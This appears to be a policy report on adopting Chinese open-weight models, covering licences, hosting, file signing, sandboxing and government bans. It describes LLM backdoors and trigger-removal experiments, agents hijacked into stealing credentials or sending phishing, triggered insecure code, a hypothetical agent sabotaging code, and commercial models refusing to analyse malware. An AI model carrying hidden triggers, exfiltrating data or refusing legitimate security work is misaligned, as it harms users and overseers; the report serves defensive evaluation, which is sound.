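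A different clause requires products built on K3 to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or earn more than $20 million a month. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only this display rule, so the separate agreement is new (Willison, 2026).

Neither rule applies to organizations that run K3 only for their own staff, such as a hospital, or to companies that use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. A host below the revenue threshold also needs no agreement. Companies that only pass requests on to another host don't count as hosts.

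The licence doesn't give Moonshot access to a cloud company's servers or to customers' prompts. But it does create a business relationship between Moonshot and the cloud company that wasn't necessary before, and Just Security warns that customers might never see the terms. The agreement could cover only payment, or it could also require usage reports or particular serving software. A customer who chose an American cloud to avoid any dealings with Moonshot has reason to ask what the agreement requires.

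The American data company Databricks already publishes customer terms for Kimi models, which it describes as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot". Customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing model, and Databricks can suspend access if it suspects a breach. The terms are undated and don't name a Kimi version or describe what Databricks agreed with Moonshot. Still, they show that a host's customers can have fewer rights than people who download the weights, since K3's own licence allows modification and fine-tuning.

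### The argument for trusting open weights

The best argument for open weights is that the developer gives up control. After release, it can't see the prompts, react to what a target does, or withdraw a file that turns out to be incriminating. The user can record the file's hash and check later that nobody has changed the weights. A Just Security article that argues for restrictions on Chinese models accepts that people can inspect the weights and run them entirely on American hardware, beyond Beijing's reach.

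Downloading the weights helps protect against surveillance and later tampering, but less against a backdoor. People can measure anything they like in open weights, but they can't yet work out from those measurements everything the model will do. Access to the weights is still valuable because researchers can examine the same file again when better methods exist, which they can't do with a hosted model that the developer has since replaced.

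Any hidden behaviour in the weights also comes with the download. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself and found that the model wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain political phrases. A checkpoint with a fixed hash keeps any faults it has, whereas the operator of a hosted service can correct a fault for every customer at once.

The claim that no data leaves the building is true of the weights alone, but not of every system built on them. CAISI tested agent hijacking on locally run weights, and Christakis gives the rates behind the twelvefold difference that NIST reported. Agents running on R1-0528 tried to send out users' login details in 37 percent of cases, compared with an average of 4 percent for the American models. Agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of tests, while agents running on GPT-5 sent none. A company that moved such an agent from DeepSeek's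 API to its own machines would still have this weakness unless it cut off or restricted the agent's network access.

Most organisations also can't run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so just loading them into memory would take about 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Organisations that can't afford this have to rent the model, choose a smaller one or use a compressed copy.

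### Which arrangement suits which threat

To keep source code or customer records away from a Chinese developer, a company can run the model on a non-Chinese cloud or on its own machines. The choice depends on how much it trusts the cloud company, and perhaps the government that company answers to. An Indian ministry might reasonably want its own machines for work that an American firm would be comfortable running on Amazon's cloud.

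Users can properly check for silent changes to a model only if they run it on their own machines. Customers of a cloud company have to trust that it runs the checkpoint it claims to, although a large cloud company has little to gain from substituting another and would lose business if someone found out. The developer's own service is the worst choice for anyone who might be a target, because the developer can single out that customer for an altered model at any time.

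If a trigger was planted before the release, where the model runs matters much less than what it can do. An agent on an employee's laptop can read the same files whether the model runs on that laptop, in Virginia or in Hangzhou.

Malicious files are the one threat for which the hosted service is safest, because any harmful code in a model's files runs on the machines of whoever hosts the model. Christakis reports that the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights, but did find altered versions that could run code as soon as someone loaded them. An adopter that moves from the API to its own machines becomes responsible for distinguishing the official files from altered ones.

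## Which precautions reduce the risk, and by how much?

An adopter can nearly eliminate the risk from tampered copies and malicious files, and can sharply limit the damage a backdoored model could do. No precaution reliably removes an unknown backdoor from the official weights. The official guidance doesn't estimate how much each measure lowers the overall risk, and nobody else seems to have measured it, but it is fairly clear which threats each one covers:

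| Precaution | Threat it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the developer's account and check hashes | Fake accounts, altered files | Anything the developer put in the files | An hour or so per release |
| Signed models | Tampering by a model hub or someone who has broken into it | Anything in the files before signing | Small, if the developer signs its releases |
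| Component list | Base models and software that nobody knew were in use | The model's behaviour | Staff time to keep the list current |
| Safetensors only | Code that runs when a pickle file loads | Templates, Python files, the weights | Almost none for recent models |
| No remote code | Malicious Python files in the release | Flaws in the serving software, the weights | Some new types of model won't run |
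| Current serving software | Known flaws that let a model's files run code | Undisclosed flaws, the weights | Regular updates and retesting |
| Restricted network access and permissions | Theft of data and keys, harmful commands | Insecure code, wrong answers | The agent can do less by itself |
| Review of generated code | Insecure code | Subtle flaws, harm done before the review | Some of the time the model saves |

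### Checking where the files came from

In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, updated their joint advice on AI supply chains. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, they recommend hashes and digital signatures but warn that these checks miss any change made before publication. They also advise organisations to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved.

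An intruder who controls a model hub could replace both a file and the hash shown beside it, so an adopter should get the hash from a second source. For Qwen, that source could be Alibaba's hub, ModelScope.

Signing is a more thorough way to detect tampering. The developer hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The adopter checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if even one byte of the weights or the chat template has changed. An intruder at the hub can't sign a new manifest without the private key.

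*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), claims that with signing, the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". This is true only if adopters know which key belongs to the developer and refuse files without a valid signature. CoSAI also recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the model before publication. It recommends verifying the signature again just before loading the model.

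In April 2025, engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer announced a tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reports that it has since built signing into NVIDIA's model hub and Google's Kaggle. In January 2024, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face marked signed uploads as verified but did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could not check the signatures themselves.

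A signature on the official weights, like a hash, doesn't cover compressed copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". An adopter can avoid it by verifying the official weights and then compressing them itself.

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum information that a list for an AI system should include beyond the usual software entries. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). A list can't reveal a backdoor, but if someone found one in a Qwen checkpoint, a company with good lists could quickly identify every product built on that checkpoint.

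Most developers supply too little information for a complete list. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Developers name a base model for 29.6 percent of them and any training dataset for 7.1 percent. Some of the others have no base model to name, but nearly all models have training data.

If an "open source" model's training data and process are unavailable, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends treating it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing the risk more strictly, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Most Chinese open-weight releases fit that description, as do most American ones.

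### Limiting what the model can reach

A company can restrict a model's access without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The eight agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions its task requires.

A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list would have stopped the credential theft in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration. But each allowed connection weakens this protection. For example, an agent that can send code to an outside hosting service could include a stolen key in the code. Keeping keys out of the agent's folders is safer.

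The NSA, CISA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain call rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential for AI agents. Asking a person to approve each command can prevent an obvious theft, but someone who approves a hundred commands a day will probably stop reading them closely.

A flaw in code that a model writes inside an isolated network will still reach the company's customers with the next release, so somebody has to review the code.

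Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of flawed programs, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the model writes flawed code 19 percent of the time, 57 flawed programs in every 1,000 get through, compared with 190 without review. If a customer's name raises the rate to 27 percent, 81 get through instead of 270. In this example, reviewing every program helps far more than switching to a model without the bias. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of flaws designed to look harmless.

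### Can further training remove an unknown backdoor?

The agencies list pruning (deleting some of the weights), compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt some malicious changes to a model, though these methods often reduce its performance. The agencies don't claim that they remove every backdoor. Editing the weights directly has similar drawbacks. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which is about unwanted knowledge, not backdoors, lists incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities as concerns.

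Most defenses designed for backdoors require the trigger, a clean version of the model or a lot of computing power. Someone who distrusts an official Qwen release has neither the trigger nor a clean version. To get around this, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore one known trigger would also make it ignore others (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, June 2026).

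The team used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight triggers, each a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Gaperon already had the language triggers from pre-training, so the team added only the other six.

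To remove a trigger, the researchers trained the model on about 84 million tokens of web text. In 1 percent of the samples, they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore it. They then tried every trigger on 1,000 new texts. A control model received the same kind of training without any triggers, but its backdoors kept working, so clean training of this length was not enough to remove them.

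Removing one trigger sometimes removed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also stopped the French one. In the larger Gaperon, removing either language trigger removed the other. Removing the lowercase trigger, which the team had planted later, also weakened the language triggers from pre-training. This last result is the most encouraging for adopters because it suggests they could weaken a developer's earlier trigger by planting and removing one of their own.

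The fixed sentences were much harder to remove. In the larger Llama, they still appeared nearly 100 percent of the time after the team removed other kinds of triggers, and even removing one fixed sentence did not reliably remove the other. This matters because a backdoor that steals credentials may have to produce one particular command, which is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. The team did not test harmful commands or insecure code.

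Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how two removals change the network. For prompts that contain trigger B, they measure how much each component's activation changes after training against trigger A, and again after training against B itself:

*distance = sum over all components of |average change from removing A − average change from removing B|*

When the distance was small, removing A usually stopped B as well. In the larger Llama, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But nobody can calculate the distance without knowing trigger B, so an adopter can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

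The training also had a cost for Qwen. These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Original | After planting the triggers | After removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 53.7 to 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 to 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.1 to 62.7 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.5 to 49.9 |

The Qwen models lost about 5 and 6 points according to Bouger and colleagues' own figures, although their text says scores stayed within half a point of the originals. Nearly all of the loss came from planting the triggers rather than removing them, but an adopter who used this method on a downloaded Qwen model would have to do both. The team worked with base models, so the effect on a finished coding assistant is unknown.

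All the triggers in the main experiment had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When the team replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger. But the original pair had not affected each other much either, so the result doesn't settle the question. The researchers point out that an attacker could design a backdoor to resist this treatment.

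The method is promising research but not yet a way to make a downloaded model safe. Any such treatment also produces a new checkpoint, which the adopter would have to test from scratch.

### Running the same task with only the user changed

A company can use paired testing to check whether a model writes worse code for it than for others. It gives the model the same task twice, keeping the checkpoint, template, settings and other wording the same, and changes only the user's identity, for example from "a software company" to the company's own name. Whoever judges the code should not see which identity was in the prompt. It also helps to test a few unrelated names, because the model may react to any name.

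A model's answers vary from run to run, so a handful of pairs proves little. For two groups of equal size, the number of programs needed in each is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of flawed code. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference that really exists. For a rise from 19 to 27 percent, roughly what CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1:

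*n = 7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.1971) / 0.08² ≈ 430*

The company therefore needs about 430 programs for each identity, or 860 in all. With 250 of each, the most that CrowdStrike had for any one phrase, the chance of detecting such a difference is only about 57 percent. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Flawed code rises from 19% to | Programs needed for each identity |
|---|---|
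| 22% | About 2,800 |
| 27% | About 430 |
| 35% | About 120 |
| 50% | About 33 |

The formula assumes that the programs are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Repeating ten tasks 43 times would produce 430 programs, but the result would apply only to those ten tasks, so it is better to use many tasks with a few runs of each. If the judge misclassifies 9 percent of programs of either kind, the measured rates move closer together and the company needs about 730 programs per identity. Testing ten identities instead of one raises the number by about as much, because a difference is more likely to appear by chance in ten comparisons than in one.

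Paired testing is suited to finding triggers that occur in a company's normal work, such as its name, country or customers, but it can't find a secret phrase that testers don't think to include.

### A Qwen coding model inside one company

Suppose a company with 200 programmers makes software for hospitals and wants a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one high-memory graphics processor, so the company doesn't need a compressed copy from a third party.

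An engineer downloads the release from Qwen's official account to an isolated machine, accepts only safetensors weights, and compares the hashes with those of the ModelScope copy. The engineer also reads the configuration and template, then stores the approved files in an internal registry. The servers load the model only from that registry. The engineer's work takes perhaps a day the first time.

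The company runs the model with a current version of vLLM and leaves remote code off, which has no drawback with this model. The server needs no internet access to answer requests, and the firewall blocks all its outgoing connections.

The agent needs more permissions than the model server because it has to edit files and run programs. For each task, the company starts a new container, a restricted environment that it deletes afterwards. The container holds a copy of one project and no passwords, keys or patient data. It can connect only to the model server and an internal store of approved software packages. This is probably the most annoying restriction for the programmers, since the agent can't read documentation online and somebody has to approve every new package.

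The agent can propose changes but not merge them. An automated scanner checks each proposal, and a programmer reads it before it goes into the product. Review is likely to be the largest continuing expense. If each programmer spends half an hour a day on it, the company spends 100 hours a day, though they would have to review much of the code whoever wrote it.

Before the launch, the company runs a paired test with 430 programs for a neutral customer and 430 for a hospital it serves. At two minutes per program, the test takes one machine about 29 hours, and preparing the tasks and attacks takes much longer. The company has to repeat the test when it changes the model, so it will adopt new versions later than competitors that skip it.

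Several things could still go wrong:

- The official weights could contain a trigger that makes the model write subtly insecure code. The paired test would miss it unless the trigger was in the prompts, and reviewers would miss some of the flaws.
- A trigger phrase in a document or someone else's code could make the agent sabotage the project it is working on. It couldn't contact an outside server, but it could hide confidential information in code that the company later ships.
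- The model could suggest a malicious package with a plausible name, and an employee could approve it.
- An undisclosed flaw in vLLM or the container software could let the model's files or the agent's commands reach other machines.
- A programmer who finds the restrictions tiresome could run the same model on a laptop with full internet access.

The file checks and the firewall are worth using in almost any deployment, because they take little effort and work even if nobody identifies a trigger. Beyond that, how far the company should trust the model depends on the task. The company can check a script that converts file formats against known answers, but a missed flaw in the code that controls access to patient records could be serious. It could reasonably use Qwen for the script and have its own programmers write the access controls.

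## What restrictions have governments imposed, and on what evidence?

Most government restrictions on Chinese AI models name only DeepSeek and apply only to public bodies and their contractors. The usual reason is that DeepSeek's service sends data to China. That is a good reason to avoid the company's app and hosted API, but it doesn't apply to weights an agency runs on its own servers. No government seems to have justified a ban by citing a backdoor found in a model's weights.

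### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, US Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. His department made the order public only on 19 October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), agencies must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

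Mullin used a 2018 law that grew out of an earlier DHS ban on Kaspersky software in federal agencies. Under it, a council of officials from several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends what to do. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. The supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can challenge an order in a federal appeals court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The council doesn't publish its recommendations, so outsiders see only the evidence DHS put in the order.

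In ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, DHS said that the company collects personal details when people open accounts and may track their devices. DHS also said that DeepSeek keeps data in China, where the law gives the state broad access, so the Chinese government could obtain what American officials type. It warned too that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

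Of these reasons, only the one about content applies to weights on an agency's own machines. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are not evidence about a safetensors file that an agency loads with vLLM. CAISI's finding that attackers could easily hijack DeepSeek's 2025 models would have better supported removing local copies, because that weakness is in the weights.

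The concern about Chinese servers applies equally to the hosted services of Alibaba and Moonshot. However, CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that DeepSeek was the only Chinese AI developer DHS named. The Alibaba model that Reuters found on a federal website in September therefore seems to fall outside the order.

"DeepSeek implementations" is also a vague phrase. It probably covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights under another name, as Rakuten AI 3.0 apparently does. It might cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or even Kimi K2, which borrowed DeepSeek's type of network. Contractors need to know what it covers because many must now make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they and their subcontractors have supplied or used. They have three business days to report any covered product they identify, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates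 New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Agencies had 60 days, until 22 September, to request an exception. The order became public almost four weeks after that deadline. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it presumably needs an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models on government machines.

### What the Department of War has barred

Congress has barred the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, from using AI developed by DeepSeek, by the hedge fund High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The department had 30 days to remove this AI, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. Booz Allen writes that the department has already banned "the use of Chinese AI models" on its systems,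 but the mandatory ban covers only AI from these developers.

For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only had to consider issuing guidance. Unless he issues it, this section does not bar defence contractors from using Qwen or Kimi. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as a ban on AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which is broader than the text.

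Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, so it applies whether a contractor uses the app, the API or downloaded weights. Congress gave no reasons in the section, but it allowed waivers for research, security testing and critical missions. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have since issued their own orders against DeepSeek under the 2018 law. Neither gave reasons, and neither order is as broad as the DHS order, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

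### Earlier bans in the United States and abroad

The bans of early 2025 mostly covered DeepSeek's app and website. In March, the US Commerce Department told its staff not to download, view or access any DeepSeek app or website on government equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. New York, Virginia and Texas had already banned DeepSeek from state devices.

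South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. Its intelligence service said that DeepSeek recorded typing patterns that could identify users and sent the data to Chinese servers. Taiwan told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, warning that information might leak across the border. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, citing the amount of data the company collects and the Chinese government's power to demand it.

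Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order doesn't affect, for example, a hospital in Milan that runs the weights itself, because DeepSeek doesn't process the hospital's data. France was considering banning DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, but by July 2026 its Albert service was trying out DeepSeek V4 Flash. A government concerned only about data transfer can consistently ban the Chinese service and run the weights itself.

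Japan, whose Geniac programme has supported a model built on Qwen, appears to have warned its ministries about DeepSeek instead of banning it.

| Restriction | App and API | Downloaded weights | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order, 2026 | Covered | Covered, it seems, even inside other companies' products | Data reaching China, insecure app, possible malware, biased content |
| Section 1532 of the US defence act | Covered | Covered | None in the section |
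| US Commerce Department, 2025 | Apps and websites covered | Not mentioned | Access to sensitive information |
| New York, Virginia and Texas | Covered on state devices | Depends on each state's wording | Data security |
| South Korean ministries | Access blocked | Not affected | Data collection and leaks |
| Taiwan's public bodies | Covered | Unclear | Data leaks |
| Australian agencies | Covered | Unclear, though "products" could include them | Data collection and foreign access |
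| Italy's privacy order | DeepSeek's own service covered | Not affected | Privacy |

### Booz Allen's default block

Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other "untrusted" models by default from government and critical infrastructure. One of its arguments is that banning a model later won't remove the insecure code it has already written, because nobody can trace that code once programmers have merged it into a product. Booz Allen compares this to the equipment that American telecoms companies bought cheaply from Huawei and ZTE, which is now costing billions of dollars to replace.

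The point about leftover code is sound whether or not anyone planted the flaws. Booz Allen's standard for trust is less convincing, because it would exclude any model that "cannot be proven trustworthy", and no test can prove that about an American model either. In practice, models would be excluded based on the developer's country, including Kimi K2.5, which wrote the most secure code of the five models Booz Allen compared.

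Booz Allen also calls the block symmetrical, because China has not approved any American frontier model for public use. This may be a reason for a trade measure, but it isn't evidence about Qwen's security.

It is less strict with private companies, which could use Chinese models for sensitive code after independent tests if they had contractual control and monitored the models continuously. A company that downloads Qwen for free usually has no contract with Alibaba beyond the licence, so requiring contractual control would favour models bought through a host.

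### Testing first and restricting later

Just Security proposes a slower approach, arguing that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The government would test Chinese models and publish the results, and NIST would write voluntary standards for a trustworthy model. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the standards first. Federal contracts could later make them binding, as defence contracts did with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. Just Security estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

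After that, the Commerce Department could use its rules on foreign information and communications technology and services (ICTS). These rules let it prohibit transactions involving technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, if the risk is unacceptable. ICTS rules can apply to any American business, whereas, according to the eCFR, orders under the 2018 procurement law bind private companies only if they are federal contractors or subcontractors. Just Security suggests using the ICTS rules to stop companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

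In June 2024, the US Commerce Department used its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) against a single company, Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to a user's computer. The department concluded that this made the risk unacceptable however well the software worked, and it didn't have to show that Kaspersky had planted anything. By the same reasoning, it could bar Moonshot's products without finding a backdoor in Kimi.

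A ban on Kimi would be harder to enforce than the one on Kaspersky. The department stopped new sales and then updates, but did not penalise people who kept using the software. Antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without updates, so customers had a reason to switch. A downloaded checkpoint needs no updates and will work as well in five years as it does today. The argument about privileged access also applies better to an agent that can read an employee's files than to weights on a server with no internet connection.

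The connected-vehicles rule of January 2025 covers a category of technology rather than one company. It bans certain hardware and software for internet-connected cars if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied them. A similar rule for AI could cover every Chinese developer but restrict only some models or uses. Just Security recommends using test results to decide which ones to restrict.

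Carmakers can ask their contracted suppliers where a part came from, but a software company that downloaded a model from a hub may not be able to find out what the model was built on. The vehicle rule also exempts open-source software if all its human-readable source code is public. Open weights would probably not qualify, since developers seldom publish the training code and data, but the department would have to decide this in any rule for AI.

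Courts might also block a ban on downloads. The ICTS rules are based on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 partly for this reason, and it is unclear whether courts would treat model weights the same way.

### The case for using open models

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Nvidia has also signed open letters against restrictions on open-weight models. Just Security notes that an industry letter on open-weight models, dated 27 July 2026, doesn't mention China. A general defence of open models doesn't address concerns about who trained a particular one.

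Nvidia benefits when more people run their own models, because they need chips whichever country the models come from. Huang's political position has also weakened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he resigned on 12 November during a scandal linked to chip exports to China, and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but others have made a stronger case.

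Hall (2026) reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. A ban on Chinese models would have made the investigation harder, unless an American open model could have done the same.

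Another reason for companies outside the United States to want weights they can keep is that neither the US nor the Chinese government can remotely switch off a checkpoint already on their own machines. In an unpublished letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

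Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading. He is probably right, but his argument concerns malicious people who want a powerful model. A ban could still protect a power company from a flaw in its own software, even if millions of copies of the model circulated elsewhere.

China might restrict the supply of its models. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies and immediately began requiring exporters to register certain transfers of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft covers some of the largest models, with thresholds that include two trillion parameters and a world top-ten ranking. The controls would not cover access through apps and APIs, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect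 open-weight ecosystem* (2026). If China adopted the draft as written, foreigners who wanted the best Chinese models might have to use the hosted services, which are the worst choice for confidential data.

### What could a ban enforce?

By mid-November 2026, American policymakers had discussed restricting Chinese open models but had not adopted a general ban. Singh reports that a source at a Chinese AI laboratory told Nikkei Asia that US lawmakers could make it illegal to download and deploy the models. The threat of penalties would deter cloud companies and other large businesses, because they have lawyers and public products. It would do little to deter a programmer running Kimi on a private machine, and Just Security acknowledges that no ban can recall weights already downloaded.

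Derivative models make enforcement even harder. A list of banned hashes would miss every compressed or fine-tuned copy, and a list of names would soon be out of date. At the rate Hugging Face reported for early 2026, people would have uploaded roughly 16,000 to 18,000 Qwen derivatives in the 88 days between Mullin signing the order and its formal publication. That order doesn't cover Qwen, but a ban that did would have to deal with these new uploads.

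An investigator who has a suspected derivative's weights can compare them with the original model's. If a company offers the derivative only through its own service, the regulator would need the power to demand the weights. Contractors have no such power over their suppliers, so a contractor could make a reasonable inquiry, receive an honest but mistaken answer, and keep using a banned model.

The Trump administration has also considered requiring companies to disclose when they use Chinese models. Just Security calls such labels meaningless without public test results. Customers would learn little from them about a model's safety, but if someone later found a backdoor, the labels would help identify affected products, as a component list does.

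The plan to test models first requires backdoor tests that don't yet exist. CAISI can measure how easily an attacker hijacks an agent, so a standard for resistance to hijacking is feasible, but a backdoored model could meet it.

Congress gave the Department of War until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so the department might never assess a model that a small team uses for dangerous work. Congress separately told the department to write security rules covering data poisoning and tampering, but writing rules won't provide the missing detection method. For now, a government worried about backdoors has to judge AI models as the Commerce Department judged Kaspersky, by who could compel the supplier and how much damage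 the product could do.
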